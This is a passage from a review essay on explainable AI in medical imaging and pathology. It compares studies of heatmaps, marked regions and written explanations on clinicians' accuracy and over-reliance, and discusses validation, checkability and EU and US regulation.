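Nicolson and colleagues found a similar average result when clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound, but the results varied widely between clinicians. The explanations compared parts of the ultrasound image with parts of earlier images, roughly as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they saw at 30 weeks. The ten clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. It fell further to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

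One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after. Another went from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with it on every image at both stages. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve (the correlation between reported helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). But the model's average error was only 9.4 days, so anyone the explanations persuaded to follow it more closely would usually have improved, whether or not they understood it.

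If anything, their trust fell. Average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, though the change was not statistically significant in such a small group. Agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice fell significantly, from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations clashed with the way some participants judge age by eye.

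*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason to suspect this. Twelve British radiographers, all qualified to write diagnostic reports, read X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders. For each image, they saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and then the AI's diagnosis of normal or abnormal. In 66 of 144 judgements about images they considered abnormal, the heatmap highlighted none of the areas they had identified. Yet the group's majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of 30 examinations.

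The radiographers trusted the AI more when they agreed with it, and agreement with the heatmap correlated more strongly with trust (0.58) than agreement with the verdict did (0.37). They said the AI would definitely change their mind in only two of 216 answers. The study can't show whether heatmaps improve accuracy, because everyone saw them and the radiographers' own majority diagnosis was used as the correct answer. The results do suggest that experts judge a heatmap by whether it matches their own reading. If so, radiographers may trust an AI less when it correctly highlights a fracture they missed.

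### Naming the feature as well as the place

The most favourable results for trust come from a tool for diagnosing melanoma. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms, because a heatmap shows where the AI responded but not why.

In a dermatology study, 116 clinicians, 82 of them board-certified dermatologists, judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each clinician read the same 15 images three times: without AI, with ordinary AI and with AI that gave explanations. They trusted the system significantly more, and were significantly more confident in their own diagnoses, when the AI gave explanations than when it did not. The paper's abstract does not report a gain in accuracy over ordinary AI.

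Everyone saw the explained version last, so practice may account for some of the rise, but probably not all of it. Two other studies, one by Jin and colleagues and one by Nicolson and colleagues, also showed explanations last and found no rise in trust at that point.

A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. The 76 dermatologists, reading 16 images, scored 2.8 percentage points higher on balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with explanations than with AI that gave none. That is less than half an extra correct image per dermatologist. Their eyes also paused on more points when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. Despite the average gain, accuracy could still have fallen on the images that the AI got wrong.

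The contrast between the melanoma and ultrasound results fits a 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the review as finding that clinicians' trust often rises when explanations are clear, clinically relevant and in line with medical intuition, and can fall when they are ambiguous or overly technical. Explanations that raise trust in this way are plausible, but they may still accompany a wrong diagnosis.

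### Boxes on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray experiments have tested explanations closer to what a pathology tool displays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared AI advice with and without a marked region on the X-ray. The marks helped doctors who were not radiologists, though the benefit depended on the advice being correct. Radiologists showed no significant improvement. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" can probably find the shadow unaided, but an emergency doctor may need to see where it is.

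A larger trial, run in 2022, was published in the journal *Radiology*. Its 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from what they believed was an expert-level AI. The advice was right on six X-rays and wrong on two. The trial compared "local" explanations, which boxed the part of the X-ray behind the diagnosis, with "global" ones, which gave a typical example of the disease to compare with the patient's X-ray. Three radiologists prepared both kinds by hand, so neither could show how a real model worked.

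| | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was significant when the advice was right but not when it was wrong. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect there. Every group received an explanation, and no physician recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the low scores in the bottom row partly reflect how hard those cases were.

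The trial also measured "simple trust", its researchers' term for how quickly a physician adopts the AI's diagnosis. This is closer to reliance than to trust. Physicians who saw boxes followed the advice faster and more often, whether it was right or wrong. But they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful or feel surer of their diagnoses, and Kraft and colleagues conclude that the effect was largely unconscious. Dr Yi, one of the researchers, warned in the RSNA release against relying too much on the computer "because AI is not always right".

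Expertise mattered here too. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The boxes were tighter at high confidence, so perhaps non-radiologists needed an exact location, while a rough one was enough for radiologists.

### Written reasons and wrong advice

Clinicians like written explanations, which can supply information that a box on an image leaves out. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations also help them. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person read 80 X-rays with AI advice, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The order of the conditions varied from person to person. Participants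 believed they were using four different AIs, but the same model produced all the predictions. The researchers chose cases so that it was right on 70% of them.

The model was trained on radiologists' reports, so its explanations read like a radiologist's, with details such as the location and severity of a finding. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, separately from whether the diagnosis was right.

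Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. Text alone made participants more inclined to agree with the AI, which they did 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

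Participants also preferred the text version, ranking it first on average and the heatmap version last, below no explanation at all. They estimated that the heatmap AI was 17% less accurate than the text AI, although the two were equally accurate. Measuring only trust or preference would have favored the text version, which did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

The quality of the explanation mattered as well. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the midpoint of the radiologists' ratings and looked at each combination with right and wrong advice:

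| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More correct explanation | Supports a right answer | Makes a wrong answer convincing |
| Less correct explanation | Casts doubt on a right answer | Helps the reader notice the error |

An explanation can be correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, such as when it accurately describes a cloudy area at the base of the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a fairly correct written explanation than when it had none.

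Text with a heatmap worked best when correct advice had a good explanation or wrong advice had a poor one. In those cases, the combination raised accuracy over no explanation by 6.3 points in one part of the paper and 4.3 in another. Readers could use the heatmap to check whether the text agreed with the highlighted area. When correct advice had a poor explanation or wrong advice had a good one, accuracy with the combination was 3.9 points lower, a result of borderline significance.

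Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment published in 2026. They asked 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, which came with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model since overtaken by newer ones, in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

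Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the short answer. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors.

Their figures for wrong advice only partly support this conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of readings with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25.0% with the short answer when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't. So step-by-step reasoning did not make them better at rejecting errors than the short answer did. The list made them worse at it. They adopted its first diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of readings when that diagnosis was wrong, even though the right one was further down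 the list in three of the seven cases.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the short answer and 13 for the first item on the list. When the researchers analysed only the cases on which all three formats were equally correct, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference, and that a separate analysis adjusting for correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. But the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain came from reading the reasoning. The short answer often included a brief reason too, so the comparison was mostly between less and more explanation.

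Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 doctors and medical students (15% were students) to rate X-ray diagnoses shown with eight kinds of explanation and with none. A box with a written report did best, scoring 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. The heatmap scored 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24). Half the diagnoses shown were wrong, and overall 50% of participants trusted the wrong ones. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

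Wagner and Schlippe found the most false diagnoses with the heatmap, whereas Kayser and colleagues found that text alone did more harm than a heatmap when the AI was wrong. The larger study by Kayser and colleagues is the better guide here, because Wagner and Schlippe's participants saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis for each kind of explanation. One unusually difficult X-ray could therefore explain why a particular kind did poorly.

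### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in who took part, what they saw and how often the AI was wrong.

| Study | Readers | Explanation | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Effect on overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | Neurosurgeons and trainees | Heatmap | 12% | No significant change |
| *Radiology* trial | Radiologists and other physicians | Box or example image | 25% | About 5 points higher with boxes than with examples |
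| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and students, not radiologists | Heatmap, text or both | 30% | No significant change |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Three written formats | 20% to 35% | 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with a short answer |

How often the AI is wrong can by itself reverse a result. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, readers given wrong advice were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, but overall accuracy hardly differed. The AI was right in 70% of cases, so if overall accuracy was exactly equal, readers must have been about 3.1 points more accurate with text alone in those cases. If readers behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, text alone would come out about 2 points ahead overall, although readers would still catch fewer of the AI's errors with it.

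Correct explanations help mainly if explanations tend to get worse when the advice does. A model that writes fluent, medically sensible sentences for every diagnosis gives the reader no sign that its advice is getting worse. Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, is a separate property, and none of the experiments on text measured it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that language models' explanations may not be faithful.

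In their own data, unlike with the chest X-rays, radiologists followed the list's wrong first diagnosis more often when its explanation was incorrect (80.0%) than when the explanation was correct (63.3%). There were only seven wrong diagnoses, so the difference may come from the particular cases.

Experts seem to gain less from being shown a location. Besides the result from Gaube and colleagues, the reporting radiographers almost never changed their minds after seeing a heatmap. Experience protects less against being misled by text. The radiologists in the language-model experiment had practised medicine for an average of 13.6 years, yet most still followed the first diagnosis on the list when it was wrong. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning was broadly similar across levels of experience.

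Some types of explanation are easier to reject than others. A radiologist can easily see that a heatmap highlights the wrong bone. A written explanation that describes real findings but draws the wrong conclusion is harder to reject, because the radiologist has to work out the diagnosis themselves, which is the task the AI was meant to help with. This may be why readers in three of the studies found heatmaps unconvincing but were persuaded by text even when it was wrong.

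### What carries over to slides

The effect of wording probably carries over to pathology best, because pathologists and radiologists read sentences in much the same way. Pathology tools that write out their findings could therefore increase automation bias while getting better ratings than heatmaps. Showing the text beside the tissue it describes seems safer than showing the text alone, but only one experiment supports this, and its participants were not specialists.

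Results about location apply less well to pathology. A chest X-ray fits on a screen, so the reader has seen all of it before a box appears, but a pathologist cannot view a whole slide at high magnification at once, and a mark may lead them to glands they have never examined. Marks are therefore likely to help expert pathologists more than they helped expert radiologists. They may also do more harm by drawing attention away from the rest of the slide, as happened with xPath. The X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues could not detect that harm because readers assessed one named finding per image, and the experiment did not measure what they missed elsewhere.

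A pathologist who specialises in prostate biopsies is like the radiologists in these studies. A general pathologist examining a rare tumour may be more like the emergency doctor reading a chest X-ray, and might gain more from a marked region. The same pathologist could switch between these two situations several times a day.

The ultrasound study is the nearest comparison for targets that nobody can see in the tissue, such as a gene mutation. Its participants had not trained to estimate fetal age by eye from these images, and the explanations led some to follow the model more and others to follow it less. Pathologists who see an explanation for a predicted mutation may also split this way, because they too would have little independent basis for judging it.

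The timing of AI help may matter as much for slides as it does elsewhere. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professionals to mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings, which are signal traces, not images. Transparent AI help given as a check after the person's own first pass improved the median accuracy of the marked events by about 30% over help without explanations. Pathologists also read the slide themselves before seeing results from Paige Prostate or Galen.

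There are two reasons to discount the 30%. First, the transparent version showed confidence scores and the decision threshold as well as explanations. Second, the correct answers came from the same clinical standard that the developers had used to train the AI, so changing an answer to be closer to the AI's tended to raise a person's score. Most participants preferred to have help from the start, which was faster.

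Explanations also take time to read. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants averaged 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a heatmap, about 20% longer. A pathologist with a dozen cores from one patient may not spend the extra time on every mark. Participants in the mitosis study rarely opened their explanation cards.

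## Whether trust should rest on explanation, validation or direct checking

A pathologist can have good grounds for trusting a mark without opening an explanation. When the software marks a few crowded glands on a prostate biopsy, the pathologist may already know that the tool did well on thousands of earlier slides, or may zoom in and see cancer. An explanation of why the tool marked those glands is a third possible ground for trust.

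Validation results show how often the tool is right on slides like those tested, while a faithful explanation shows what drove a particular output. A pathologist can check whether that output is correct by looking at the glands, whatever drove it. Most of the debate in medicine is about whether clinicians need an explanation as well as validation results.

### The case for explanation

Test results help least when the pathologist and the tool disagree, which is when Plass and colleagues most want an explanation. Even a tool that is usually right in these disagreements will sometimes be wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 biopsies. Its accuracy figures can't show which cases it got wrong, but an explanation might.

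An explanation can also reveal that a model uses a shortcut. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites models that were meant to detect a collapsed lung but relied on the chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain. Plass and colleagues similarly want explanations to help laboratories see whether a tool will work under their own conditions.

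Pathologists are also responsible for the reports they sign and may have to defend them to a colleague or a patient. Plass and colleagues argue that experts can take responsibility for an AI-assisted decision only if they understand what the output was based on. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, adds that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify such decisions.

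This argument is weaker than the other two, because a plausible reason also makes a wrong diagnosis easier to defend. Innani and colleagues use "justifiability" to mean whether a hospital can reasonably defend its use of a tool. For a Gleason-grading tool, they list validation, calibration, fairness across patient groups and agreement with standard care as evidence, none of which explains an individual grade. They also want pathologists to be able to override a grade, record the disagreement and trigger a review. Pathologists can do this without knowing why the tool chose the grade.

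### The case for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They instead recommend rigorous validation, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to get what people hope for from explanations. They also warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

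Medicine has many precedents for the view that trust should rest on validation rather than explanation. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the persuasive rationale that removing as much tissue as possible should stop breast cancer from coming back. Trials then showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic operations.

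Strictly requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy if the best model is the hardest to explain, although GleasonXAI named its features without losing accuracy. Supporters of explanation can reply that accurate advice is useful only if pathologists act on it. Suppose pathologists miss ten cancers when reading alone. An opaque tool flags nine of the ten, and they accept six of the flags. An explainable tool flags only eight, but they accept seven. They would find one more cancer with the less accurate tool. This could happen only if explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice, and experiments so far show that such explanations often make wrong advice more persuasive too.

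The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) mostly favours validation. It asked 37 experts, including oncologists, pathologists, computer scientists and a patient advocate, to vote anonymously over four rounds on what an AI-based biomarker needs before routine use. Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues (2025) report in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* that the panel considered three things essential: a sound reference standard, good performance against it, and evidence that the performance holds up in other settings. They write that explainability "may not be mandatory".

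The panel still recommended explanation methods as "sanity checks" against shortcuts. These checks include the randomisation and deletion tests described earlier, and adding blur, unusual stains or stray text to see whether the model relies on them. Developers can run them all before a hospital buys the tool. Used this way, explanations mainly help to audit the model, and the pathologist may never see them.

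The evidence the panel wants depends on what the tool does. If it counts something that pathologists already count, the developer should compare its counts with those of at least two experts who can't see its results or each other's. To replace human assessment, such a tool should have an error rate no higher than the variation between trained readers. If the tool predicts a patient's response to a new treatment, the panel wants prospective clinical trials.

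The main weakness of relying on validation is that the evidence often doesn't exist. Aldea and colleagues note that more than 40% of the AI devices with FDA approval in 2024 lacked clinical validation data. Even good results apply only to the conditions tested, and a new scanner or stain could make them out of date, so the panel also wants hospitals to monitor a tool continuously after adopting it.

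### A position in between

Innani and colleagues think the need for explanation depends on the task and how new the tool is. Established medical devices have earned trust because they have been used for years and their limitations are well understood, which isn't yet true of most pathology AI. The researchers propose that ordinary heatmaps may be enough for low-risk uses such as sorting slides. Moderate-risk tools should come with measured attributions and a test of whether these reflect what the model actually relied on. High-risk tools should have several kinds of explanation, tested across hospitals.

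The proposal is reasonable as a demand on developers but harder to defend as a way to win clinicians' trust. If explanations matter most while a tool is new, they will raise trust when there is the least evidence that the tool deserves it. The high-risk group also includes tools that predict response to treatment, and a pathologist can't tell from the tissue whether the explanation of such a prediction is right.

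*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments for and against, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. This distinction depends heavily on the clinician using the tool, because if they can't tell a right output from a wrong one, the tool is close to autonomous in practice.

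### Making the answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For a single decision, the paper argues, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. If a tool marks some glands because of a scanner artifact, and the glands turn out to be cancerous, a pathologist who examines them will still make the right diagnosis.

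Their main example is a maze. Someone has to say whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers "yes". To check that answer alone, the person would have to solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, they only have to check whether the line crosses a wall. This can confirm the "yes" but can't disprove it, because another path may exist even if the AI's path crosses a wall.

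Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tests of whether a person and an AI that gives explanations do better together than either does alone, counting some papers twice because they used two tasks. The pair did better in all five tests where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made the answer checkable. In the other 24, the pair did better only three times, and in those three it did equally well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations made an answer checkable, presumably knowing the results. The five tests with checkable answers were one maze task and four question-answering tasks. In the only clinical task in the table, treating sepsis, the pair did not do better.

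If checking is easy, even a poor tool can help. In another of their examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80% right alone, while the AI gets only 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and do the rest themselves:

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

The gain is small, and it ignores the time spent on checking. But a validation study of this AI alone would have rejected it.

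In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. They tested their suspicion that people accept wrong answers because checking isn't worth the effort, rather than because of an unavoidable bias. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, those who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers, because tracing the AI's path to check it saved them a lot of work. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned more money.

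A much simplified version of this account has three quantities: the effort of a check, $c$, the chance that the tool is wrong, $q$, and the loss from accepting an error, $L$. If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when:

$$c < qL$$

Suppose a pathologist would spend 200 seconds to avoid one wrongly counted cell, and 5% of the tool's marks are wrong. Checking a mark is then worth up to 10 seconds. Glancing at the cell takes less than that, while studying an ambiguous heatmap may take more and still not show whether the mark is right. If a better version of the tool is wrong on only 1% of marks, a check is worth just 2 seconds, so people may stop checking even though the tool still makes errors.

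### A dividing cell and a mutation

A marked mitosis is almost as easy to check as a path drawn through a maze. The pathologist zooms in on the cell and looks for condensed chromosomes, which takes seconds. Plass and colleagues want Ki-67 software to calculate its percentage from the nuclei it has marked, so that pathologists can check it in the same way. Aldea and colleagues say the outputs of such counting tools are easy for experts to verify.

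Pathologists can check the software's marks directly, but they don't always agree on what counts as a mitosis, and the software may have missed dividing cells even if every mark is correct. Negative results are harder to check, because when Paige Prostate reports no area of interest, the only way to confirm it is to read the slide.

A heatmap doesn't make a predicted mutation any easier to verify. The pathologist can confirm that the highlighted cells are tumour cells, but only a genetic test can show whether they carry the mutation.

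Survival predictions can fall between the two. Plass and colleagues describe a model for colorectal cancer whose high-risk groups often had small clusters of tumour cells close to fat. A pathologist can see whether a slide has these clusters, but not whether they shorten a patient's life. Plass and colleagues want independent studies to establish that.

| Output | What the pathologist can check by looking | What still needs other evidence |
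| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked mitosis | Whether the cell is dividing | Whether the tool missed other mitoses |
| Ki-67 percentage with every nucleus marked | Whether the marks are right | Little, if the marks cover the right area |
| "No area of interest" | Nothing, without reading the slide | How often the tool misses cancer |
| Predicted *EGFR* mutation | Whether the highlighted area is tumour | The mutation itself |
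| Predicted survival | Whether a named feature is present | Whether the feature predicts survival |

Conde, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *A Boveri perspective on cancer biomarker testing using artificial intelligence*, blame a lack of trust for the slow adoption of tools that predict mutations. They hypothesise that standardised annotation of tissue features would make such tools more explainable. This annotation might well help researchers find shortcuts that the tools rely on, but a pathologist who confirmed every annotated feature would still not know whether the gene had mutated.

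Hospitals can check these tools' predictions by running a standard test afterwards. Aldea and colleagues want a standard test to confirm every negative prediction unless the tool has proved at least as good as that test. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have the mutation. A tool that detects 95% of the mutations and correctly clears 75% of the other patients gives 610 negative results. Of these, 600 are right, so the tool looks very reliable. The other ten patients could miss out on a drug that targets their mutation, and no heatmap would show which patients they are.

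EAGLE, a tool that predicts *EGFR* mutations from ordinary lung cancer slides, shows how direct checking can work. According to Aldea and colleagues, it reduced the need for a rapid *EGFR* test that used up tissue, while every patient still had full genetic sequencing. The sequencing results provide a check on every prediction. Its developers also ran a "silent" trial, in which a tool makes predictions on current patients without affecting their care. When the ESMO panel considered a tool whose error rate was no worse than the variation between standard genetic tests, 28.6% of the experts would still want a confirmatory test before treatment.

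When there is no time to check a prediction, Fok and Weld recommend relying on the clinician or the tool, whichever is more likely to be right. They object to calling reliance inappropriate just because the advice turned out to be wrong, since following a tool with an excellent record is sensible even when it fails. This makes validation the only basis for trusting predictions that nobody can inspect. However, a clinician who always defers to the tool can never do better than the tool alone.

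### Designs that prompt checking

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, one remedy is better explanations and another is changing when and how the software presents its output.

#### Reading the slide first

Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends that pathologists record their own assessment before they see the AI's, to protect their independent judgement. Casu is the medical officer of a company that sells AI software for pathology, and he calls this strategy only "plausible". (He also overstates the evidence for the problem, mistaking the 7% from Rosbach and colleagues for the share of initially correct estimates that wrong advice overturned.)

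No pathology study described here compares reading the slide before seeing the AI's marks with seeing them from the start. Pathologists who read first still search the whole slide, which xPath's users tended to neglect. But the AI then can't shorten the reading, so a laboratory that bought the software to save time would gain only a second check.

#### Showing uncertainty

Casu also wants software to show where its predictions are uncertain. The radiology review treats uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanation, because they indicate how reliable a prediction is without giving a reason for it. In practice, they help pathologists decide what to check. Suppose a tool makes 100 marks, ten of which are wrong, and labels 20 of the 100 uncertain. If eight of the ten errors are among those 20, a pathologist who checks only those marks will catch all eight, whereas checking 20 marks at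 random would catch about two.

This works only if the tool tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. Models often report high confidence on slides that look unlike their training data, and a pathologist would then have less reason to check the errors among the "certain" marks. In the liver cancer study, the assistant showed pathologists a probability for each diagnosis, and its wrong advice still did harm. The ESMO panel asks developers to report calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match real outcomes, and pathologists shouldn't be shown an uncertainty display without that information.

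#### Forcing reflection

Some designs make people think before they accept the advice, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such designs reduced people's acceptance of both wrong and correct predictions. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a laboratory that chose software by asking pathologists which version they trusted could choose the worse one.

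Forced reflection takes time by design, and Fok and Weld say it also requires more mental effort and lowers satisfaction. A ten-second delay on each of 200 marks would take up about 33 minutes of a pathologist's day. A laboratory could reserve the delay for cases where the pathologist and the tool disagree, but this would not address errors they share.

Fok and Weld mention a more radical option, in which the AI shows evidence for and against several answers, recommends none of them, and leaves the decision to the person. For a difficult biopsy, the screen might list the features that suggest cancer and those that suggest inflammation. This avoids anchoring people to one answer, but they lose the benefit of a correct recommendation, and someone still has to check the evidence.

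#### Warnings and records

Casu proposes labelling outputs "for review" instead of "confirmed" and prompting pathologists to verify when they disagree with the tool. He says this can materially reduce uncritical acceptance but cites no experiment. The warning in the mitosis study did not prevent over-reliance. Majority voting worked better but needs several readers.

His most useful suggestion may be to record each disagreement between the pathologist and the tool, including which reading was accepted and which proved correct. After a few months, a laboratory would have figures for how the tool performs on its own slides. The record would miss errors that nobody noticed, so the laboratory would also need to recheck a sample of the cases where the pathologist and the tool agreed.

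### What the law requires

Neither European nor American law requires a pathology tool to display a heatmap or a reason for each output. Innani and colleagues complain that regulators in both places do not specify what counts as enough evidence of explainability, so developers don't know what to provide.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent body's assessment before sale. Most diagnostic pathology software falls into this group. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible for it must be able to stay aware of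 automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard or override that output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses that doesn't include reading pathology slides.

Developers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

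One of those laws is the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which has applied since May 2022. Products that were already on the market have until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 to comply fully, depending on their risk class. Plass and colleagues describe the three kinds of evidence it requires from a manufacturer:

- scientific validity, which is an established link between the output and the patient's condition
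- analytical performance, which is how reliably the tool produces the correct output across its intended uses
- clinical performance, which manufacturers evaluate in studies with medical experts

The regulation does not explicitly require explainability. Plass and colleagues argue that scientific validity requires it, because nobody can demonstrate the link with a black box, but their own example suggests otherwise. To validate the colorectal survival model, they want studies showing that clusters of tumour cells near fat are associated with survival in new patients. A developer could run the same kind of study on the model's risk score without knowing which feature produced it.

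A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, which has since been revised, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when a decision is urgent. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, however good its explanations are.

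In 2024, the FDA also published nonbinding principles on transparency with the Canadian and British regulators. The regulators recommend that manufacturers tell users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic where that information is available. Paige Prostate and Galen both reached the American market without explanations for the areas they mark.
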